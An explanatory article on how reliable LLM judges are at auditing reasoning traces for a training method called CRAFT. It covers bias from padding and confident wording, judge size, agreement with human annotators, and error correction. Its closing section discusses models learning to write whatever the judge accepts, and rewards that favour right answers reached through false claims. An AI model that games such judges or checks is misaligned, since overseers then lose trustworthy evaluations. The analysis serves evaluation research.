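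The faulty copies would also measure bias propagation directly. Changing the answer to "Sweden" should affect only the answer check. If the judge fails the plan check on 2% of the sound traces but on 30% of the copies with a wrong answer, the error has spread to the plan check in about 28% of cases. The effect of padding would be the difference in pass rates between the padded copies and the plain ones. If a judge passes 10% of the plain faulty copies and 25% of the padded ones, padding is hiding errors from it, even if it agrees well with people overall.

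Rewriting the traces must not change the correct verdicts. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Brittlebench* when they added typos and paraphrases to benchmark questions. An LLM judge read 100 examples of each type of change per benchmark, and three experts labeled smaller samples of the changes most likely to alter the meaning. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the question kept all its crucial information. A similar check on the padded and confident traces would save annotators from reading every version in full.

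The researchers should also vary the wording of the judge's questions. Romanou and colleagues found that a single wording change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. Their models were answering benchmark questions rather than judging, but the judge's yes/no questions are also prompts, and a result that depended on one phrasing would be of little use.

The experiment would need many traces. With 400 comparisons, Soumik could reliably detect only improvements of at least about four to five percentage points. Detecting an effect half that size usually takes four times as many comparisons, or about 1,600. The plain faulty copies would need human annotation, but most of the remaining work would be calls to the judge.

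If the separate checks missed fewer padded and confident errors than the single yes/no verdict, the experiment would support Liu and colleagues' reason for splitting the judgement. If both methods missed the same number, separate checks would still help locate a fault, but they wouldn't limit bias.

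## How capable must the judge be?

Splitting the judgement helps only if the judge can answer the separate questions. Liu and colleagues use Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they describe as a "high-capacity" LLM. This openly available model from 2025 has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. It is larger than the models it judges, which have between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, but far from the strongest models of 2026.

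The judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is worse at the task than at least one of the models it judges. When it answered MuSiQue questions in the four-field format, 40.12% of its answers were exactly correct, compared with 53.13% for the 7B model after CRAFT training. Much of this gap comes from the format. When the models had to write only an answer, Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 48.78% and a 7B model trained for that format reached 49.95%.

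A model's ability to answer questions is a poor guide to its ability to judge reasoning. A judge doesn't have to be better at answering questions than the model it judges, because it receives a finished trace. To check that Ingrid Moe was born in Denmark, it has to read document 4, but it doesn't have to pick that document out from the distractors or work out the order of the hops. Conversely, in tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions to problems that it could solve.

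In one direct test, the model's reasoning version probably did worse than random guessing at judging the professional reports in ProfBench. CRAFT's traces are much shorter and simpler than those reports, so the result may not carry over, but it shows that a large model isn't necessarily a competent judge.

### Small judges, and judges that reason first

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three of the smaller Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, as judges. The judges had to pick the better of two responses, so guessing would be right half the time. On a set of difficult chat responses, the smallest model was right 44.5% of the time, and 46.6% when it reasoned before choosing. Reasoning first raised the largest model's accuracy from 60.1% to 78.8%. Jayarao and colleagues conclude that a judge needs a minimum level of capability.

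The minimum model size for a usable judge depends on the task and the prompt. The smallest model scored 83% on easier chat responses when it reasoned first. On safety questions, it scored below 50% with a plain prompt and 58% with seven worked examples in the prompt.

On the safety questions, a written rubric raised the largest model's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3% and the middle model's from 71.6% to 84.5%, but lowered the smallest model's from 47.8% to 44.0%. If the same holds for an audit, narrow questions won't help a judge that is too weak to apply them.

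To test for bias, Jayarao and colleagues gave the 4-billion-parameter model irrelevant cues, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one response, and counted how often its verdict stayed the same. They didn't run this test on other models. The verdict stayed the same about 91% of the time on average when the judge reasoned first and about 85% when it didn't. Padding the worse response had the largest effect, lowering these figures to 83% and 74%. Reasoning used about 1.8 times as much computation as a plain prompt. Seven worked examples used about eight times as much and improved accuracy by less than half as many points as reasoning did.

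Qwen3 models can run with or without this reasoning, and Liu and colleagues don't specify which mode their judge used.

### Planted errors and missing steps

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested three models from 2025, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, as judges of reasoning traces. They started with 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems in which human annotators had approved every step. An LLM then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps, for instance by changing "add 19*x*" to "subtract 19*x*". Mittal and Arike call following from earlier steps "causality", but it concerns the logic of the written trace, so it belongs to trace faithfulness rather than causal faithfulness.

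In one task, the judge received a single step and the steps before it, and decided whether the step followed from them. In another, it received the whole solution and had to identify the faulty step or report that there was none. Mittal and Arike repeated both tasks with the original solutions to count false alarms.

| Result | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step: flags the altered step | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
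| Single step: flags a sound step | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: reports an error in an altered solution | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: identifies the altered step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole solution: reports an error in a sound solution | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

No judge was best on every measure. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps in the single-step task, but it also flagged nearly 30% of the sound steps. o4-mini caught almost as many with about a third of the false alarms, and it was the best at locating an error in a whole solution. All three judges were much better at reporting that there was an error than at locating it. On average, they placed the error too early, perhaps because they stopped at the first step that looked suspicious.

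The false alarms on whole solutions would be a serious problem in an audit. If 20 of 100 traces contained an error, a judge with o4-mini's rates would flag about 19 of those 20, but also about 32 of the 80 sound traces, so more than 60% of its flags would be wrong. Some of the false alarms may be real errors that the human annotators missed. Mittal and Arike used only one prompt for each task, and a better one might improve the results. CRAFT's judge seems to raise far fewer false alarms on its own shorter traces, about 4% on the grounding check.

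The judges often missed different errors, and Mittal and Arike suggest that combining them could raise detection above 98%. But if the combination flags a step whenever any one judge does, it also keeps every false alarm, so it would flag at least the 29.6% of sound steps that DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged.

The wording of the error mattered too. The altered steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols than the ones it missed, which were more often in ordinary language. CRAFT's traces are nearly all in ordinary language, so a judge might miss more of their errors, although it can compare the traces' claims with documents.

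To test whether judges notice missing reasoning, Mittal and Arike removed between 10% and 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution. The judges scored completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of those steps gone, their average scores were still between 2.91 and 3.29, while the reference scores averaged 2.17. With 10% gone, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the top score 95% of the time, and its scores had almost no correlation with the reference scores.

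The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which was given the original solution and the removed steps, so they show what a judge would conclude with more information, not what a person would. Still, a judge that overlooks gaps could let reasoning that skips a sub-question pass CRAFT's plan check. The plan makes such a gap easier to notice because it lists what the reasoning should cover. The judges in this experiment had no such list.

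### Judging responses against documents

In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested judges on a task closer to claim grounding. Their benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, has 2,000 pairs of responses based on documents. The judge must compare the responses first on whether they were right to answer or decline, then on faithfulness to the document, completeness and concision, in that order. It gets credit only if it picks the better response whichever is shown first, so random guessing would score 25%. The best of the 20 judges, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model o1, scored 55.3%.

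The 55.3% average combines very different results. On pairs that differed in faithfulness, o1 scored 84.4% for answers to questions and 59.2% for summaries. On pairs of answers that differed in conciseness, it scored 15.3%. CRAFT's grounding check resembles the faithfulness pairs and doesn't depend on the order of two responses, so the average underestimates how well o1 would do on it.

Larger judges generally did better. On faithful answers, Llama 3.1 scored 34.8% with 8 billion parameters and 58.0% with 70 billion. But MiniCheck-7B, a small model that specializes in detecting unsupported statements, scored 83.2% on the same pairs. It also scored 70.4% on summaries, beating o1. Part of its advantage may be that it rates each response separately, so the order of the responses can't affect it. CRAFT could try a specialized model like this for the grounding check and keep a general one for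 the other checks.

Judges can also be right for the wrong reason. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations that six judges gave for their correct choices and decide whether each choice rested on the intended criterion. Accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points when only choices that passed this check counted as correct. Most of the choices that failed it concerned completeness and conciseness, not faithfulness. GPT-4o itself scored only 45.8% on the benchmark, so its assessment of the other judges is uncertain.

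More computation didn't reliably help. A majority vote among three judges rarely beat the best of the three, and running one judge ten times made little difference.

### Stronger judges are still biased

A more capable judge should misunderstand less, but it may still respond to irrelevant cues. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, treat these as separate problems. They classify fallacy oversight as an error rather than a bias, because the judge fails to notice a mistake and no irrelevant feature has attracted it. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, adds one of 12 cues to a pair of responses and measures

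bias sensitivity = correct verdicts that become wrong / all verdicts that were correct without the cue.

Leaving out the verdicts that were already wrong helps to separate bias from a lack of ability.

Among the judges that write out a verdict, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest overall sensitivity (10.2%), followed by DeepSeek-R1 (11.8%) and o4-mini (12.3%). Qwen3-8B, the tested model most closely related to CRAFT's judge, had a sensitivity of 22.2%, and padding the worse response reversed 41.2% of the model's correct verdicts.

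Accuracy didn't guarantee resistance to cues. Two judges that give numerical scores, both based on Llama 3.1 8B, were each right about 83% of the time on the original pairs, but one had a sensitivity of 11.4% and the other 23.3%. A team that compared only their accuracy would have no reason to choose the less sensitive one.

For the strongest judges, the measure may count a good deal of ordinary inconsistency as bias. After Zhou and colleagues added the cues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but also 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, the counts were 766 and 303, and accuracy fell by about 10 points. The difference between stronger and weaker judges is larger when measured by the fall in accuracy, although the cues made even the strongest judges less accurate.

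The judges in these four studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates probably don't apply to the strongest models of 2026. Those rates are more informative about CRAFT's judge, which is also from 2025. But a 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6, still missed more than a quarter of the inconsistent transcripts in Santano's tests.

### Preference for its own family

A judge may also favor text that it wrote itself, or text by related models. This is hard to measure, because a strong model may give its own responses high scores simply because they are good. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human scores to separate preference from quality. In simplified form, their model is

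judge's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *c* (if the judge wrote the response) + *d* (if a relative wrote it) + error.

Here *a* accounts for how strict or lenient the judge is overall, *b* is how closely it follows the human scores, *c* is its preference for its own responses, and *d* is its preference for responses from its model family.

In one of their illustrations, *a* is 0, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.25. The judge then gives a response with a human score of 0.5 a score of 0.40 if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it. If the judge's own response had a human score of only 0.2, it would get 0.41, and comparing only the judge's scores would suggest that the judge treated both writers equally.

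Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models, none newer than 2024, respond to 596 prompts and score their own and one another's responses. Three people also rated each response. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own responses higher than the human ratings warranted, and they also overrated responses from other models in their families. Llama 3 8B scored its own responses lower than the human ratings warranted.

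The human ratings were noisy, with an average Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, of only 0.28. The regression therefore doesn't fully correct for quality, and some of the real superiority of a strong model's responses can look like self-preference. This could explain part of the result, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models tested.

CRAFT uses a Qwen3 model to judge Qwen2.5 models during training. Spiliopoulou and colleagues didn't test any Qwen model, so their results can't show whether Qwen judges favor Qwen models. If they do, the preference would raise Qwen2.5-7B's figures both before and after training, so it should largely cancel out when Liu and colleagues compare the two.

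Comparisons with other families are more vulnerable. On MuSiQue, the trained 7B model has a Faithfulness of 83.87% and GPT-5-mini has 83.42%, so a preference worth half a percentage point would reverse their order. Qwen3-30B-A3B gave its own traces only 68.80%, so it doesn't pass everything it writes, but people might have passed even less. To measure the preference, annotators would have to read traces from several families, but all 500 traces in CRAFT's human comparison came from its trained 7B model.

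### What judging costs

The judge also has to be fast enough to assess every trace during training. Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model with and without the judge on the same hardware. With the judge, each update took 135.5 seconds instead of 110.5, and the full run took 11.74 hours instead of 9.58, an increase of 22.6%. Each update requires 512 judge calls of five to seven seconds each, which would take 43 to 60 minutes if run one after another. They add only 25 seconds because many calls run at once and overlap with the rest of training.

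The judge requires extra hardware as well as extra time. Four of the eight graphics processors (GPUs) run the judge, and the other four train the model. If a team without a judge could use the judge's four GPUs for something else, its run would take 4 × 9.58, or about 38, GPU-hours. With the judge, the run takes 8 × 11.74, or about 94, nearly two and a half times as many.

A judge would cost more if it were larger, reasoned at length, or answered each check in a separate call. A team that can't afford a stronger judge for training might still be able to use one for evaluation, because ten runs of 1,000 questions produce 10,000 traces to judge per dataset, compared with about 160,000 in a training run.

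## How is the judge's reliability measured against human annotators?

To measure a judge's reliability, researchers usually draw a random sample of traces, have people answer the same yes/no questions about each one, and count how often their answers match the judge's. The sample should be random because hand-picked traces tend to be clear cases. The annotators should not see the judge's answers, since someone who knows that a claim passed may look less hard for a reason to reject it.

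Liu and colleagues compared the judge with two human annotators on 500 traces that the trained 7B model wrote for MuSiQue questions. The annotators, both from the field of natural language processing, independently assessed the traces on the judge's four checks.

### From four counts to Cohen's kappa

On each check, a trace falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the judge passed it and whether the humans did.

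| Check | Both pass | Both fail | Only the judge passes | Only the humans pass | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning follows the plan | 393 | 78 | 15 | 14 | 94.2% | 0.81 |
| Reasoning cites only listed documents, and at least one | 370 | 80 | 33 | 17 | 90.0% | 0.70 |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 410 | 71 | 9 | 10 | 96.2% | 0.86 |
| Documents support the claims | 375 | 83 | 25 | 17 | 91.6% | 0.75 |
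| Average | 387 | 78 | 20.5 | 14.5 | 93.0% | 0.78 |

Agreement is the share of traces in the first two groups. For the plan check, it is (393 + 78) / 500 = 0.942.

Some of this agreement would happen by chance. The judge passed 408 of the 500 traces on the plan check (81.6%) and the humans passed 407 (81.4%). If each had passed traces at random at these rates, they would have both passed 66.4% of the traces (0.816 × 0.814) and both failed 3.4% (0.184 × 0.186), so chance agreement is 0.698.

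Cohen's kappa compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the plan check, kappa is (0.942 − 0.698) / (1 − 0.698) = 0.81, so the judge achieved about 81% of the possible improvement over chance. A negative kappa would mean that the judge agreed with the annotators less often than if it had assigned passes at random.

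Liu and colleagues describe the average kappa of 0.78 as "substantial agreement", the conventional label for values from 0.61 to 0.80. The label doesn't depend on what the judge is used for, so it doesn't show whether 0.78 is high enough for an audit.

The judge and the human annotators agree least on the citation check, which Liu and colleagues call the most prone to ambiguity. This is surprising, because a program could do this check. For nearly all of the 50 traces on which the judge and the annotators disagreed, a program would show which of them was wrong. If the annotators misread a fair number of the lists, they probably made mistakes on the other three checks too.

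### How often the judge passes a broken trace

The humans passed most of the traces, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them 81.4% of the time on the plan check, 77.4% on citations, 84.0% on answers and 78.4% on claims, an average of 80.3%. Its kappa would be 0 on every check. The judge's 93.0% agreement is better than this average, but only by 12.7 points.

For an audit, the most important traces are the ones with a broken link. A *false pass* is a trace that the judge passes on a check and the humans fail. The false pass rate is the share of human-failed traces that the judge lets through:

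| Check | Traces the humans failed | False passes | False pass rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 113 | 33 | 29% | 22% to 38% |
| Claims | 108 | 25 | 23% | 16% to 32% |
| Plan | 93 | 15 | 16% | 10% to 25% |
| Answer | 80 | 9 | 11% | 6% to 20% |

The intervals are wide because each rate depends on only about a hundred of the 500 traces. They still show that the judge is better at catching a broken link between reasoning and answer than at catching a citation outside the list.

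The judge made the opposite mistake much less often, failing between 2% and 4% of the traces that the humans had passed, depending on the check. On every check, it was more than four times as likely to pass a trace the humans had failed as to fail one they had passed.

This leniency hardly affects the totals. On the claims criterion, the judge passed 400 traces and the humans passed 392. Few traces were broken, so a high rate of false passes among them produced only 25 errors, and 17 errors in the other direction offset most of those. The judge missed nearly a quarter of the traces with unsupported claims, but it could look almost perfect if only the pass rates, 80.0% and 78.4%, were compared.

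On the claims criterion, 25 of the 400 traces the judge passed, or about 6%, contained an unsupported claim. This share depends on how often the model makes unsupported claims. If half of a model's traces contained one and the judge made mistakes at the same rates, about 19% of its passes would be false. The 23% is therefore a better description of the judge, and the 6% applies only to traces much like these.

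### When nearly every trace passes

Kappa is designed to correct for chance agreement, but it also changes with the share of traces that pass. Suppose the judge keeps the same error rates on the claims check, passing 95.7% of sound traces and failing 76.9% of broken ones, while the share of sound traces varies:

| Traces that humans pass | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.3% | 0.73 |
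| 78.4% (the actual sample) | 91.6% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 94.7% | 0.57 |
| 99% | 95.5% | 0.24 |

Agreement rises while kappa falls, although the judge is equally good in every row. When 99% of the traces are sound, chance agreement alone is about 94%, so the judge can beat chance by at most about 6 percentage points. It loses most of those points by wrongly failing a few sound traces.

A low kappa can therefore come from lopsided labels, from a poor judge, or from both. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) provide an example of both in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, which studies whether a language model represents the next step of a programming task before it starts writing that step. They extracted a short description of the step from the model's internal activity, and an LLM judge decided whether the description matched the code the model then wrote. To validate the judge, they had 12 people review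 130 descriptions in total and gave the same descriptions to two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (used in the study) and GPT-5.

The human annotators accepted 122 descriptions and rejected 8. GPT-5 agreed with them on 122 of the 130 (93.8%), but its kappa was only 0.18. A judge that accepted every description would have had the same agreement rate, and GPT-5 came close to doing that. It rejected only one of the eight descriptions that the annotators rejected.

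Claude's agreement was only slightly higher, at 96.2%, but its kappa was 0.69 because it caught six of the eight rejected descriptions. Both judges were compared against the same lopsided labels, so the labels can't explain the large gap between their kappas. Kappa reflects a real difference between the judges that agreement almost hides. However, eight rejected descriptions are too few to establish how reliably either judge catches bad ones.

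Lopsided labels can also make kappa low even when annotators usually agree. *RFEval* is a benchmark that plants flawed reasoning in a model's trace to test whether the model's answer changes. Han, Lee and Do (2026) had two graduate students review each of 70 planted passages and decide whether it was usable. About 90% of the students' answers were yes. They agreed 85.5% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.205.

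In that review, 19 of the 20 answers on the ten logical-reasoning passages were yes, so the two students agreed on nine of the ten. Chance agreement was 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, slightly higher than the observed 0.9, so kappa was −0.05. On three other tasks, every answer was yes. Agreement was perfect, but kappa was undefined because its formula gives 0/0.

Han and colleagues therefore also report an adjusted kappa that treats chance agreement as 50% whatever the labels:

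adjusted kappa = 2 × agreement − 1.

The adjusted kappa for their review is 0.71. The adjustment removes the penalty for lopsided labels, but the result contains no more information than plain agreement. In the study by Sen Sharma and colleagues, GPT-5's adjusted kappa would be 0.88, even though GPT-5 accepted the seven bad descriptions. No single number is reliable on its own here, which is a good reason to publish the four counts, as Liu and colleagues do.

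The same problem would affect a validation of CRAFT's judge on HotpotQA. The judge's overall verdict is yes for 96.31% of the trained 7B model's traces on that dataset, so a random sample of 500 would contain only about 18 with a no. If human annotators failed a similar number, researchers would need several thousand traces to estimate the false pass rate as precisely as on MuSiQue.

### How well people agree with one another

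Human answers also vary, which limits what any comparison with them can show. A kappa of 0.75 between a judge and a person would be about as good as anyone could expect if two people also reached 0.75 with each other, but disappointing if they reached 0.95.

Han and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 as the judge. It identified which answer a passage supported and whether the passage pointed out the flaw in the planted reasoning. Eight graduate students labeled a sample in the same way, with two students per item, for a total of 1,035 decisions.

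| Label | Two people | A person and the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer the passage supports | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Whether the passage identifies the flaw | 0.700 | 0.703 |

The judge's kappa on flaws was 0.703, but the students agreed with one another no better than that, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the question rather than the judge. It can be hard to say whether a passage has identified a flaw or just moved on to a different argument.

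A judge can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two annotators each make mistakes on 10% of traces, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with each of them 90% of the time. A judge that only matches human–human agreement, like the one in *RFEval*, therefore probably makes about as many mistakes as another annotator. It may still do more harm, because it can repeat the same kind of mistake on every trace, while different annotators are more likely to make different mistakes.

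At the other extreme, Shin found almost no agreement between people. Ten people each rated 30 outputs in Korean, and three people each rated 200 in English. They graded faithfulness from 1 to 5 and answered yes or no to whether the output contained an unsupported claim, a question similar to the one in CRAFT's claims check.

On the grades, Fleiss' kappa was no higher than 0.018 in either group. The three raters in the English group gave the same grade to only 4.5% of the outputs. On the yes/no question, most pairs of raters in the Korean group had a kappa near zero, and some were negative. The highest value for any pair was 0.583, for two people who had both rated the English set. So a yes/no format alone didn't make people agree about unsupported claims.

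Shin also reports that raters were inconsistent with themselves. Two people took part in both groups, and the share of outputs they flagged as unsupported changed by 28 percentage points for one and 47.5 for the other. However, the Korean outputs concerned general claims from one dataset and the English outputs scientific claims from another, so the difference in material may explain the change. To test consistency properly, the raters would have had to rate the same outputs twice.

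The raters had no specialist training, which may explain much of the disagreement. In *ProfBench*, by contrast, experts applying very specific criteria reached a kappa of 0.912. Human agreement seems to depend heavily on who the annotators are and how precisely the question is worded, so it has to be measured in each study rather than taken from another.

When people disagree this much, it is unclear what a judge should agree with. Shin also tested 15 outputs that Shin's own theory of debate predicted would be unfaithful. The human raters identified none of them as unfaithful, while six LLMs identified an average of six and the best identified nine. But the theory supplied the correct answers, and the test included no outputs that the theory predicted would be faithful, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 15 out of 15.

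Liu and colleagues don't report how often their two annotators agreed with each other, so the judge's kappa of 0.70 on citations may be close to what two people would achieve or far below it.

They also don't explain how they merged the two annotators' answers. The four counts for each check add up to 500, so every trace has one human label, and they can't have dropped the disputed ones. They may have had the annotators discuss each disagreement, or counted a trace as failed if either annotator failed it.

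The rule for combining annotators' verdicts can change the judge's false pass rate considerably, even when all the individual verdicts stay the same. Suppose that two annotators both fail 88 traces and disagree on another 40. The judge fails 80 of the 88 and half of the 40. If one annotator's objection is enough to fail a trace, the humans fail 128 traces and the judge passes 28 of them, a false pass rate of 22%. If both annotators must object, the humans fail 88 traces and the judge passes 8 of them, a rate of 9%.

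Publishing each annotator's answers separately would avoid the problem. Han and colleagues did something similar when they calculated kappa, comparing the judge's label with each student's label instead of a merged one.

### Consistent but wrong

Comparing a judge's answers across several runs is much cheaper than paying annotators. This measures consistency, but a consistent judge can make the same mistake every time.

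*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured both properties. GPT-2, a small, old model, wrote 300 responses to 100 questions, and nine people scored each response from 0 to 100. Two openly available judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then scored every response three times with the same rubric.

| Result | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
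| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

LLaMA-3-8B was the more consistent but less accurate judge. Most of its error was leniency, which repeating the question can't reveal because the judge is equally lenient each time. The nine annotators' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, which is high for a 100-point scale, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the low correlations.

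Agreement between different judges is better evidence than one judge's agreement with itself, but two judges can also agree on wrong scores. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.531 with each other, higher than either judge's correlation with the human scores, so they seem to have shared some of their mistakes.

On the 60 responses to reasoning questions, the judges' correlations with the human scores were only 0.076 and 0.130. But these figures are a poor guide to CRAFT's judge, because both judges were small, GPT-2 writes far worse than current models, and giving a score out of 100 is a different task from a yes/no check. The experiment is more useful for showing that a judge can be consistent without being accurate.

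CRAFT's evaluation runs the judge at a temperature of 0, so it chooses its most likely output each time. Repeating the audit would therefore produce nearly the same verdicts, whether or not they were correct.

### Correcting a pass rate

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its pass rate. They need two figures from the human comparison:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of human-passed traces that the judge passes. On claims, it is 375 / 392 = 0.957.
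- *Specificity* is the share of human-failed traces that the judge fails. On claims, it is 83 / 108 = 0.769.

The judge's passes consist of the sound traces that it recognizes and the broken ones that it lets through, so

judged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Here, the true rate is the share of traces that the human annotators would have passed. Solving for it gives

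true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the judge passes 60% of a model's traces on claims, the corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.769 − 1) / (0.957 + 0.769 − 1) = 0.369 / 0.726, or about 51%. The judge overstates the pass rate by nine points, compared with 1.6 points in the actual sample, because there are more broken traces that it can wrongly pass.

The correction is only as accurate as the two error rates. The specificity estimate comes from 108 traces, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 84%. Correcting the judged rate of 60% gives 44% at the lower limit and 55% at the upper limit.

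Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* that this formula, usually called the Rogan–Gladen correction, is sensitive to errors in the estimated rates when there are few human labels. This is partly because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, although those labels are also direct evidence of how many traces are sound.

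Shen and colleagues compare the Rogan–Gladen correction with maximum likelihood, which finds the combination of true rate, sensitivity and specificity that makes all the labels, human and automatic, most probable. CRAFT's 500 human labels alone give an estimated true rate on claims of 78.4%, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. By a rough calculation, adding an unlimited number of judged traces from the same model and dataset would reduce the standard error to about 1.6 points with the Rogan–Gladen correction and about 1.2 with maximum likelihood.

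For traces like those people have already annotated, even unlimited use of the judge improves the estimate only moderately. The judge is most useful for models and datasets that nobody has annotated, but its error rates are also least certain there.

Shen and colleagues' own method adds a constraint for cases with few human labels, keeping the judge's error rates within ranges that the labels make plausible. These ranges are 75% credible intervals, each of which has a 75% probability of containing the true rate, given the labels and a neutral starting assumption. With CRAFT's counts, the specificity on claims would have to lie between about 72% and 81%. The true value should fall outside such a range about a quarter of the time, and the estimate will then be biased. Shen and colleagues accept that risk in exchange for less random error.

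In experiments, the constrained method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that use one pair of error rates for all outputs. A second version, which lets the error rates vary with the judge's confidence, reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. CRAFT's judge doesn't return a confidence level, but researchers could instead group the MuSiQue traces by the number of hops in the question, because a judge may well miss more errors in longer chains.

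All these methods assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the traces people read and the traces they didn't. In Shen and colleagues' setup, the same model wrote both sets of traces.

### Where CRAFT's error rates may not apply

Liu and colleagues use the same judge to compare many models, datasets and trace formats, but the annotators read only four-field traces from one trained model on one dataset. Most of the published figures are therefore for traces unlike those the annotators checked.

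If the judge's error rates were the same for every model, its mistakes would make real differences between models look smaller, including any real improvement from CRAFT. With the error rates on claims, a true gain of 10 points would appear as about 7, because the judged difference is the true difference multiplied by 0.957 + 0.769 − 1 = 0.726.

If the judge's error rates differ between the untrained and trained models, the measured gain could be false. Suppose that 60% of each model's traces are sound, but the judge catches 90% of the untrained model's broken traces and only 77% of the trained model's, perhaps because the trained model's mistakes are less obvious. If the judge passes the same share of sound traces from both, its overall pass rate would be about 61% for the untrained model and 67% for the trained one. To rule this out, annotators would have to read traces from both models.

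The judge's reliability on the other datasets is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues chose MuSiQue for the human comparison because it is the hardest of the three. The judge might make fewer mistakes on easier questions, but it might also make more, for instance on MultiHopRAG, a set of questions about news articles that they used as an additional test.

The published Faithfulness figures suggest that one pair of error rates wouldn't fit every model and dataset. If the overall verdict had the same error rates as the claims check, the formula would turn the trained 7B model's 96.31% on HotpotQA into 101% and the untrained model's 19.02% on MultiHopRAG into −6%. Sampling error in the two rates could explain results slightly outside 0–100%, but it isn't plausible that every HotpotQA trace is sound and that no MultiHopRAG trace is.

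The annotators assessed only the four checks, not the overall verdict on which the Faithfulness figures are based. Good agreement on the checks would carry over to the verdict if the verdict were yes exactly when all four checks pass.

The judge may be answering yes for some traces that fail a check. In the sample, it passed only 80.0% of the traces on claims, so at most 80.0% can have passed all four checks. But the same model's published Faithfulness on MuSiQue is 83.87%. The 95% confidence interval for the 80.0% runs from about 76% to 83%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

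Alternatively, the sample may contain worse traces than the main evaluation. The training results are weak evidence for this. At the end of training, the judge passed 93% of its checks on the 7B model's new traces, compared with 81.5% in the sample. Half of the training questions came from MuSiQue. If the pass rate on those had been 81.5%, even a perfect score on the other half would have brought the average to only about 91%. However, the 93% may come from a small batch of questions, and those questions may have been easier.

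The human annotators were stricter than the judge. They passed 77.4% of the sampled traces on citations, so at most 77.4% can have passed all four checks by their standard. That share is at least six points below the published Faithfulness score, and it could be much lower if different traces failed the other checks. Liu and colleagues could settle this without new annotation by counting the traces that the humans passed on all four checks and comparing the human and judge overall verdicts for each trace.

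## What happens when a model is trained to pass the audit?

CRAFT's judge helps train the models it later evaluates. Because training rewards traces that pass the checks, a model may learn to reason more soundly, or it may learn to write whatever this judge accepts.

### From an audit to a reward

CRAFT trains models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes eight traces, and each trace gets up to four scores between 0 and 1:

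- *Format* is 1 if the trace has all the required tags in the right order. If it doesn't, the trace gets 0 for everything.
- *Documents* measures how well the listed documents match the useful ones. An earlier version of the paper uses F1 for this, while the current appendix describes a score with three levels.
- *Answer* is the 1 or 0 from answer matching.
- *Audit* is the component average from the judge.

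GRPO adds up the equally weighted scores and normalizes the total using the group's mean and standard deviation. Training then makes traces that score above the mean more likely and those below it less likely. Each update uses 64 questions, so the 312 updates cover the 20,000 training questions about once.

A group of eight traces about the invented Orrin Bridge might look like this:

| Trace | Number | Format | Documents | Answer | Audit | Total | Adjusted reward |
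|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | +0.61 |
| Claims Moe was born in Sweden, answers "Denmark" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | +0.22 |
| Establishes Denmark, answers "Sweden" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.75 | −0.37 |
| Sound, but a closing tag is missing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.51 |

The two traces in the second row reach the right answer through a false claim, but this update would make such traces more likely. They score above average only because the trace with the missing tag lowers the mean. If that trace had its tag, the mean would be 3.72, the two flawed traces would get −0.52 each, and training would make them less likely. Without the audit score, they would get the same reward as the sound traces (+0.38), because no other part of the reward depends on the claims in the reasoning.

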